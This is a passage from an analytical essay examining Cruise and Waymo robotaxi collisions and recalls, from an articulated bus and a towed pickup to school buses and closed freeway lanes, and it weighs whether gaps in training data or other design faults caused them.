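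A short delay in braking is enough for that. If a bus brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and a car following at the same speed doesn't brake for two seconds, the gap will have shrunk by 4 metres and the car will be closing at 9 mph.

The software gave more weight to its estimate of the part of the bus it could not see than to its observations of the rear section directly in front of it. The joint in the bus lets it bend but hardly stretch, so on a straight road the front slows down when the rear does. The software could therefore have worked out the front's speed from the rear's.

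Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses every day, but the exact sequence in this crash was probably rare: both sections visible, then only one, then braking within seconds. Cruise had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision, and its simulations seldom produced one even under very similar conditions.

However, Cruise reported that the part of the software responsible had arrived with a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. This suggests a regression, which would be a simpler explanation than scarce training data, although Cruise did not say whether the older software would have braked in time. The company installed a fix within two days, which left little time to gather recordings, retrain a model and test it, but doesn't rule that out.

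### A pickup facing one way and moving another

On the morning of 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner.

An ordinary trailer doesn't stay at an angle like this. In the motion model that *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026) uses, the angle θ between a truck driving straight and its trailer changes at the rate

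dθ/dt = −(v / l) sin θ

Here v is the truck's speed and l is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels. The minus sign means the angle shrinks. If l is 4 metres, a trailer that starts at 20° straightens to about 1° after the truck travels 12 metres, which takes less than a second at 35 mph.

The equation assumes that the trailer's wheels point along the trailer. Waymo reported that the rearmost axle of the pickup had "a significant steer angle". Since the pickup was facing backwards, this was presumably its own front axle, with the wheels turned to one side. If the wheels are turned by an angle δ, the same geometry gives

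dθ/dt = −(v / l) sin(θ − δ) / cos δ

The angle now settles at δ instead of zero. With its wheels turned by 20°, the pickup's body would stay at 20° to the road for as long as the truck kept pulling, while its turned wheels pointed straight down the road.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the incorrect prediction of where the pickup would go to this "persistent orientation mismatch." Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted, but two common motion models would have produced a dangerous one.

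The first is the bicycle model, which treats a vehicle as a single body with one front and one rear wheel. *Social-WaGDAT* (2020), a paper on predicting the paths of road users, sets it out as three equations:

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β)

dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = (v / l) sin β

The vehicle's heading is ψ, β is the angle between that heading and the vehicle's direction of motion, and l is the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle. Under the third equation, the heading must change whenever β is not zero, so the model cannot represent a vehicle that moves at a steady 20° to its heading without turning.

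Software built on the model can represent the pickup in two ways. It can keep β at 20° and predict that the pickup will spin at more than 120° per second (for a speed of 10 metres per second and an l of 1.5 metres), or it can set β to zero and predict that the pickup will move along its own axis. In Phoenix that axis pointed ahead and to the left, out of the Waymo car's lane. At 10 metres per second, the second prediction would have the pickup move 3.4 metres sideways within a second, about the width of a lane.

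The other candidate is the ordinary trailer model, in which the pickup straightens out behind the tow truck and so also leaves the lane. Either way, the software would predict clear road where the pickup was going to be, and new observations would not correct the mistake because each new prediction would start from the same misleading angle. Extending the pickup's last few positions in a straight line would have given the right prediction, as it would have for the pedestrian in Tempe.

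Whether more training data could have helped depends on how the predictor was built. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) reported that networks which predict positions and headings separately can produce combinations no vehicle could drive. It addressed this by passing the network's output through a layer of vehicle equations. Such models remain in use, and *TPK* (2025) describes the bicycle model and a two-axle version as widely applicable. If Waymo's predictor had such a layer, more recordings of askew pickups would not have produced the right path, and the failure would reflect a representation gap. If the predictor could output any path, it could have learned this one from examples, and a lack of them would be a coverage gap.

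Waymo has not said which design it was using. In its public data set, Waymo labels each vehicle with one rigid box and one heading. This format can record a pickup at an angle, but it doesn't show how the deployed software predicted motion.

### The same mistake two minutes later

The tow truck continued to another street after the first collision, and there a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, again with its front left corner. Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA list the first contact at 10:25, with the car heading south at 35 mph (*NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7013*, 2024), and the second at 10:27, with the car heading east at 23 mph (*NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-6878*, 2023). In its other accounts, Waymo described the collisions as a few minutes apart. Neither car had a rider.

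Two human drivers would have been much less likely to make the same mistake. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of misjudging the pickup, and their errors were independent, both would hit it 1 time in 400. Errors by two copies of the same software are not independent, so if the first car failed because of the pickup's angle, a second car meeting it at the same angle was close to certain to fail too. The collisions happened on different streets and at different speeds, which supports this explanation because it makes a chance alignment less likely to have caused the first one.

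Identical software needs matching inputs to fail in the same way. Cruise ran its faulty release on 300 cars among San Francisco's buses for ten weeks and reported one collision, because the error depended on precise timing. In the towed pickup case, a car apparently only had to catch up with the pickup for the error to occur.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and took another 23 days to reach every car. Any car still without the update could have repeated the mistake. No software update could have arrived in the two minutes between the collisions, though an instruction to the rest of the fleet to avoid the tow truck might have. NHTSA later reasoned similarly about Waymo's handling of school buses. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought the one known incident was probably not the first.

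As evidence about training data, the two collisions count once. They are two results of one fault.

### A pole that the car saw

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024), the pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, not on a kerb.

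Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo did not define "damage score", but one of its older patents may help explain the term. *Determining drivability of objects for autonomous vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2019) sets aside vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, then classifies anything else in the car's path by whether the car can drive over it without damage. Without some judgement of this kind, an automated car would brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The patent doesn't show what software Waymo's cars were running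 in 2024, but it does suggest that the software detected the pole and rated it as fairly harmless to hit.

An example with invented numbers shows how a planner could then steer into a pole it had detected. Suppose the penalty for hitting an object is 100 times its damage score, and the penalty for stopping in a less convenient place is 5. If the pole's score is 0.9, the penalty for hitting it is 90 and the car stops elsewhere, but if the score is 0.02, the penalty is 2 and the planner accepts the collision. Better detection would not prevent this, because the calculation already includes the pole.

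Koopman's best guess, in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), is that the software correctly labelled the object as a utility pole, but a setting shared by all utility poles marked them as acceptable to hit. If so, changing one value could fix the fault. But Waymo listed the low score as a separate condition, which suggests that other poles may have scored higher. If scores varied from pole to pole, they may have come from a trained model, whose training data could have included too few poles rising straight out of a driving surface.

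Koopman also says that there was no mapping error and that the change to the map was only a workaround. But Waymo wrote that the update would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by adding a hard edge, which suggests that the old map did not meet them. Koopman still has a point, because a car should be able to avoid a pole in plain view without having a hard edge on its map.

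The fault could have gone unnoticed for a long time, because a kerb in the map or a bin beside the pole would have kept a car away whatever the score was. The recall covers software going back to March 2022. Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that testing had not adequately covered pulling over there. Waymo changed both the software's response to poles and the map, so it is unclear which change would have been enough.

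### Gates, chains and a rope

NHTSA had opened an investigation of Waymo eight days before the pole collision. In *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the agency listed 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's later recall covered seven collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine more that the company supplied. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. This explanation does not show whether detection or response was at fault in any one collision.

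A sensing limit is unlikely to explain the two collisions with chains, unless the chains were also invisible at close range. Lidar beams separated vertically by 0.2° are 7 cm apart at 20 metres, so a 2 cm chain can hang between them, but at 5 metres the gap is less than 2 cm. The cars were moving at 3 mph at a car park in Tempe and 4 mph in Santa Monica, and could have stopped within a metre. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

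Some of the gate collisions were different because the gate was moving. In Scottsdale, an open gate began to close as a car approached and struck the car's side. In Los Angeles, a gate arm rose for another vehicle and came down on a Waymo car that tried to follow it through. Recordings of gates opening and closing might help a car that detects a gate but doesn't predict that it will close, whereas thousands more photographs of gates would not.

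Waymo's own safety process had identified chains and gates as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA began its inquiry, and updates were already under way. The earliest of the 16 collisions happened in December 2022, almost two years before the release that Waymo treats as the remedy.

According to Waymo, that release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but the company reported at least five more collisions with chains between April and September 2025: two in Tempe and one each in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. These reports don't give a usable rate, because the fleet was growing and, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*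 (2025).

In May 2024 a Waymo car also hit a rope hanging across a car park entrance in Phoenix. A developer who collects examples of chains may still have none of ropes, so "something thin across an entrance" is probably a more useful description of the condition than "chain".

### The best candidate for a coverage gap

The four questions give different answers in each case:

| | In the training data? | Detected? | Would more examples have helped? | Known beforehand? |
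|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Such buses, almost certainly; this sequence, perhaps not | Yes | Doubtful, since a software change brought the error | The joint, yes; the error, apparently not |
| Pickup | Probably very scarce or absent | Yes | Yes, if the predictor could represent the motion | No sign of it |
| Pole | Poles, almost certainly; poles on a driving surface, unclear | Yes | Only if a trained model set the damage score | Unclear |
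| Gates and chains | Probably, but perhaps too few | Unclear, and it may vary | Probably in some of the collisions | Yes |

A regression is the best explanation for the bus collision, with moderate confidence. The pole collision was a decision failure, and confidence is high that the car detected the pole but gave it too little weight. Why it scored the pole so low is unknown. Gaps in the training data may well have contributed to some of the collisions with chains, but confidence in that is low because Waymo's account is consistent with a failure to detect the chains or a failure to respond to them.

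The towed pickup is the best candidate for a failure caused by missing training data. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", and nothing public suggests that its engineers had thought of it. This supports moderate confidence that the training data held few or no examples, but only low confidence that this gap caused the collisions. A motion model that could not represent the pickup's path would explain the record just as well.

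Waymo could settle the question with the recordings from its two cars. Its engineers would first search the training data for vehicles that stayed at an angle to their direction of travel for several seconds. They would then check whether any setting of the old predictor's output stage could reproduce the path the pickup took. If none could, the fault was a representation gap. Otherwise, they would retrain the predictor on other vehicles towed askew, change nothing else, and see whether the car left enough room.

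The test scenes should go beyond pickups. NHTSA lists an incident in Phoenix in which a Waymo car repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree, four months after the pickup fix had reached the whole fleet. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how the system handles normally stationary objects that it detects as moving. If retraining on towed vehicles also improved the car's response to a towed tree, the condition missing from the training data was broader than one badly hitched pickup.

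## Known conditions handled wrongly: school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

A pickup towed askew is a rarity, but anyone who learns to drive in the United States learns to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over conditions about as familiar as that:

| Recall | Condition | Systems recalled | Events listed | Date of report |
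|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| 26E026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| 26E035 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13, from 11 April to 18 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| 26E086 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11, from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Hand signals | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | 19 November 2026 |

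The figure of 4,488 comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays a report with a different count for the November recalls, 3,871, but that is the June number and probably a mix-up.

Any engineer listing the conditions a robotaxi might encounter would have included most of these, so if the cars failed anyway, an incomplete list is not the obvious explanation.

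### Making way for a parked bus

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It helps when a robotaxi is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the feature began making cars pass stopped school buses only after Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. The change was part of a release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

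From then on, a car could stop for a school bus with flashing lights, calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

Here is an invented example of how an old rule can start to misfire like this. Suppose the rule is that the car moves whenever the predicted chance that a bus driver intends to drive off exceeds 50%. For a bus with its stop arm out, the old predictor estimated 20% and the new one estimates 60%. The car now passes school buses with their stop arms out, although nobody has changed the rule. An engineer who tested the rule by itself would find nothing wrong, and the new predictor might well be more accurate than the old one across all traffic.

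Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix so that its cars no longer prioritized avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

This was a regression that produced a decision failure. Confidence is high because Waymo describes the mechanism in unusual detail and the dates fit. A coverage gap may have caused the regression. If the new predictor was a trained network, it may have learned from too few stopped buses with their stop arms out, and more examples might have kept its estimate below the threshold. Confidence in this explanation is low because Waymo mentions a change of priorities but does not mention retraining.

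### Passing buses after the fix

Prompted by media reports, NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 under the title *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report's description of the letter, in one incident a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district said five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

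Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates those five incidents to November. The update did not reach the last cars until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet, and the incidents are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem. But by late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall, when every car already had the update.

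In one of the later incidents, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

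The fault in January therefore differed from the one in September. The car stopped and stayed stopped, as it was meant to under the remedy, until a person answered its query incorrectly. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The weather was clear and the sun was up, so a sensing limit probably did not cause the query. A network with more training on school buses might not have needed the query, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

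On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

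The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks before the update reached every car, and the query came some 50 weeks later. If 40 of 100 incidents fell in the first period and 60 in the second, the rate would have dropped from 5 a week to 1.2. School holidays would make the drop look too large, and growth in the fleet would make it look too small.

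According to Waymo's filing, engineers in October 2025 were analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that cars sometimes passed them before the increase. Several faults can probably cause the same violation, and the recall removed one of them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the remedy.

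### Hundreds of dark traffic signals

A remote worker can cause trouble by answering slowly as well as by answering wrongly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across much of the city, and Waymo cars came to a halt at intersections. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of misbehaving robotaxis, some of which show these halted cars.

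Waymo said afterwards that its software was designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. By Waymo's count, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At two requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, a new request has 200 others ahead of it and waits ten minutes. Waiting cars that block intersections also slow down other traffic.

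Each car in the power cut faced an ordinary dark signal. The number of signals that failed together was unusual, but no single car's cameras could show that. This failure is best classified as a specification gap, with moderate confidence, because Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. More training might have made the software certain enough to ask less often, but the change Waymo announced was to give its cars outage information so that they could proceed more decisively.

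### Slowing down and driving into the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and its software rated the stretch potentially impassable, but the car slowed down and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, during extreme weather.

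Cameras and lidar detect the surface of a muddy flood much better than the road beneath it, so the car may have had no way to measure the depth. Training could teach a network to estimate depth from indirect signs, such as how much of a kerb or a parked car's wheel is still showing. But the software had already rated the water as possibly too deep, and the car could have stopped for that reason without an exact measurement.

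Waymo describes the defect as specific to "higher speed roadways", without explaining why speed matters. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, and the planner may have weighed that risk too heavily against the risk of deep water. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops from 40 mph in about 53 metres. The filing does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, so it is unclear whether stopping in time would have required hard braking.

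We have high confidence that this was a decision failure, because Waymo itself reports that the car detected the water. It is less clear why the software made that choice. If the engineers only required the car to slow down for water on fast roads, the planner worked as specified, and the deeper fault is a gap in the specification.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) with weather-related controls and map changes, keeping cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and the agency told the company to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

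Narrowing the ODD protects a car from floods only as well as someone can predict where the water will be. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such temporary restrictions are hard to make work because a company has to track real-world hazards in real time. Koopman counts the flood restrictions, along with the fixes for school buses and construction zones, as quick fixes that failed to prevent further incidents. Waymo's flood filing lists only the one event, but it is dated 6 May and could not include any later ones.

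### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before offering public rides on them in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into freeway sections that construction crews had closed.

One Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs and that the construction zones had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

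On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Cones along a freeway stand several car lengths apart, so a planner that treats each one as a separate obstacle will find room to pass between them. It has to treat the row as a boundary. The planner may also favor the closed lane because it is often empty while traffic in the open lanes is crawling. Koopman suggests that the cars may have been getting around such traffic.

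In its filing, Waymo attributes the May entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For Phoenix, Waymo cites only the failure to recognise the signs.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

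### The entries resume

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (second recall report, 26E086, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

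Starting 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other cities. It told reporters that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. As of late November, Waymo had no software remedy for the second recall and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

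The simplest explanation for the recurrence is that the June remedy was incomplete. It may have worked in most closures and failed in the rest. The new recall lists no entries into closed lanes between the end of June and 1 October. If the June update had changed nothing, entries would probably have appeared sooner, given that there were 13 in less than six weeks that spring. It is also possible that a later release undid part of the remedy, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. The public record does not distinguish between these explanations or show how many closures the cars met in summer.

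The November entries fit the open-world argument badly, because a row of cones is about the most ordinary way to close a lane and Waymo's cars had already driven through cones in May. A supporter of the argument could reply that construction zones vary widely. Crews close roads with signs, cones, barrels, trucks and flashing arrows, in layouts that change overnight, so a company may fix one layout and then fail at the next. The move from ramp signs in Phoenix to cones in the Bay Area fits this account. But every closure is new if described in enough detail, and these cars failed at a broad and familiar kind.

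Wrong priorities in the planner could explain why the failures continued after an update meant to improve recognition. Waymo could test this by replaying the November recordings with the closed lanes marked by hand, so that the planner receives correct information about the closures. If the planner still steers into a closed lane, its priorities are wrong. Otherwise, the car must have failed to recognise the closure during the original drive.

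Even if the planner's priorities are wrong, missing data could still be the cause. Koopman asks whether Waymo's trouble making fixes work is a side effect of moving to end-to-end machine learning. A learned planner may prefer the empty lane because it was trained on too few recordings of drivers sitting in traffic beside an empty closed lane. The repair would then need new examples, and what the planner learned from them might not carry over to every layout.

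Confidence is high that closed lanes were a known condition by October and that the June remedy did not fully deal with them. Waymo says the Phoenix cars failed to recognise the signs, so confidence in that is also high. That makes Phoenix the most likely case in these recalls of a gap in the training data, because temporary signs vary and most recordings of a ramp show it open. But confidence is low that a lack of examples caused the failure. Waymo's first response relied partly on better advance information about planned closures, which would help whatever the cause was.

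### Following a police officer

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

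The car evidently recognized the gesture, so training on thousands more pictures of officers with raised hands would have done little good. It seems to have lacked a way to keep following the instruction once the officer disappeared. Two other systems also lost information that was still true. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed, and Cruise's lost track of a woman when a car threw her into the air.

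The car probably recognised the officer's signal and erred afterwards (moderate confidence). Whether this was a representation gap or a decision failure depends on the software's design. If the software had no way to store an instruction from a person it could no longer see, no amount of training data would have helped. If a trained network decided how long to wait, examples of a truck passing between the car and the officer might have helped.

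Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following, and that robotaxis will have to encounter and solve a million what-ifs as they come. One is what happens if the car loses sight of the person directing traffic. But engineers can cover that case without listing everything that might block the view, by requiring that an instruction stay valid until someone changes it or the situation clearly ends.

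Hogan's better example is a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass one and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before driving in California and recalls being confused by it but staying behind the police car.

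Rolling roadblocks are plausibly scarce in driving data, and a car that has learned to pass slow vehicles could easily respond wrongly to one, which would be a coverage gap. However, California's highway police use the manoeuvre routinely, and Waymo's cars had years of experience on the state's freeways. Waymo's June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, which suggests that the requirement was too narrow. Confidence in either explanation is low because no one has published what the car detected or how its software classified the police car.

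### Waymo's account of its recalls

Waymo presents recalls as a normal part of running a growing service. Wilkins quotes a company statement calling the two recalls in November "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company's response to the school bus problem, which was that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Axios reports that Waymo believed its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo also cites its low overall crash rates.

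Waymo found the first school-bus event through its own monitoring and fixed the fault it found before filing the recall. Waymo owns its fleet and can update it within days or weeks, whereas carmakers that recall a faulty brake often wait months for owners to bring in their cars.

Waymo also calls these recalls voluntary, and it is true that NHTSA did not order them. But on 24 November 2025 Topka, the head of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it planned to file a recall for its school-bus fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so eight days later. Koopman notes that the recalls for buses, floods and construction zones all came after prominent news stories, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the coverage caused them. Koopman also asks why Waymo did not file recalls when it made the first quick fixes, and how many other quick fixes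 have never led to a recall.

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when a developer learned of a problem. Waymo's engineers had identified the school-bus fault by the end of October 2025, more than a month before the company decided on a recall. A company committee began reviewing its cars' entries into construction zones in Phoenix on 20 April 2026, four weeks before seven more cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area.

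## The open-world argument, premise by premise

A row of traffic cones is a poor illustration of a world too varied to list, but the open-world argument does not depend on it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and none of them mentions a crash:

1. Nobody can list all the driving conditions that matter, and those conditions change over time.
2. A training set is a finite sample of the past.
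3. Good behaviour in conditions that a model has seen does not guarantee good behaviour in conditions that it has not.
4. To prove that a training set is complete, a developer would need a complete list to check it against.

Therefore, no one can prove that a training set is complete.

Premises 1 and 4 are enough for this conclusion, because a proof that needs a complete list is impossible if nobody can write one. The lack of a proof matters because of premises 2 and 3. It would do no harm if the data included everything, or if models always handled whatever the data left out.

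The conclusion concerns only what developers can prove. A training set might cover every condition that matters without anyone being able to show that it does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by engineers at Bosch, makes the stronger claim that there will always be a gap between the data and the world in which the car operates. That claim needs more support, because some gaps make no difference to how the car drives.

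### Listing kinds instead of instances

The most detailed case for premise 1 also comes from Bosch. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue that public roads have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no one can describe them in a formally complete way. New ones can also appear after a car is on the market. For example, the makers of many data sets did not foresee electric scooters, and a detector trained on that data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

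The contents of the list also depend on the car's sensors. Poddey and colleagues point out that metal structures may matter for a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant for a car without a sensor for it. A developer who adds a thermal camera would have to review the list again, even though the road has not changed.

Premise 1 requires only that the list be too long for anyone to finish, not that it be infinite. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that finding enough of the unknown dangerous scenarios would be economically infeasible. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik listed the factors they had found relevant to testing an automated vehicle and conceded that any such list is unlikely to be complete.

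One objection is that engineers can list kinds of things instead of individual things. "Any obstacle in the lane" covers ladders, sofas and objects that nobody has invented yet. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly notes that scenarios vary continuously but fall into discrete categories, so completeness is easier to measure for categories. Even Poddey and colleagues accept that engineers can arguably find a complete set of a system's hazardous states if they describe those states abstractly enough.

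This works well when everything in a category calls for the same response. A car should avoid any solid object large enough to damage it, and that rule doesn't require an example of each object. The objection is weaker when the right response depends on details. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two stop signs. One is on a fixed pole, and a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. A construction worker is holding the other, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A list containing "stop sign", "pole" and "person" covers every object in both scenes but doesn't distinguish them.

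A finer list would separate the two signs but might leave out something else. Engineers can make a list complete by using broad entries, or informative by using narrow ones, but premise 1 is about lists that are both complete and informative.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) offers a way to calculate coverage that shows the difficulty. Engineers describe the ODD with parameters, some continuous (such as speed) and some discrete (such as type of weather). They multiply the ranges of the continuous ones by the numbers of options for the discrete ones, and the product is the volume of the scenario space:

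V = (range₁ × range₂ × …) × (options₁ × options₂ × …)

Coverage is the share of this volume in which the engineers have verified that the car is safe. For example, a car might follow another vehicle that is travelling at 0 to 30 metres per second and is 5 to 105 metres ahead. With three kinds of weather and two of lighting, the volume is 30 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 18,000. If the engineers have verified every combination except those with snow at night, they have covered 15,000, or 83%.

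Now suppose someone points out that the vehicle ahead might be on tow at an angle. That adds a parameter with two options, so the volume doubles to 36,000. If all the earlier work concerned vehicles that were not on tow, coverage falls to 42%, although neither the car nor the road has changed. The original 83% was correct for the parameters listed at the time, but the calculation could not have revealed that towed vehicles were missing. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) finds the same weakness in methods that describe scenarios with predefined tags, because they cannot detect an unknown scenario that the tags don't cover.

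So the objection from broad categories defeats premise 1 for some simple requirements, such as not hitting solid objects, but not for driving as a whole.

### A finite sample of the past

Premise 2 seems hard to deny, since every training set has a last recording and the car drives after that recording was made. But developers also train on simulated scenes and on images they have altered, for example by shifting them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists such alterations among the techniques that can help a developer argue that data is complete with respect to an operational design domain.

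How much this helps depends on what is missing. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) uses the term "known unknowns" for missing examples so similar to existing ones that software can label them automatically. A mirror image of a labelled pedestrian would qualify. The paper calls all other missing examples "unknown unknowns" and finds it less clear how to deal with them. A simulator can combine a familiar street with familiar fog, but it can include a pickup travelling sideways only if a person or program proposes that scenario. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some new combinations, though probably not enough.

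Whether a finite training set is enough depends on how well the model generalises from it. A network that has learned from pedestrians at 20 and 22 metres will normally recognise one at 21, so it does not need examples at every possible distance. However, a model can still fail on cases that fall between its training examples. Koopman describes a model that has learned about dry roads and wet roads and might treat a damp road as completely dry.

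### Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

A network can respond correctly by luck to something that was not in its training data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a new road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops, so the gap in the data does no harm.

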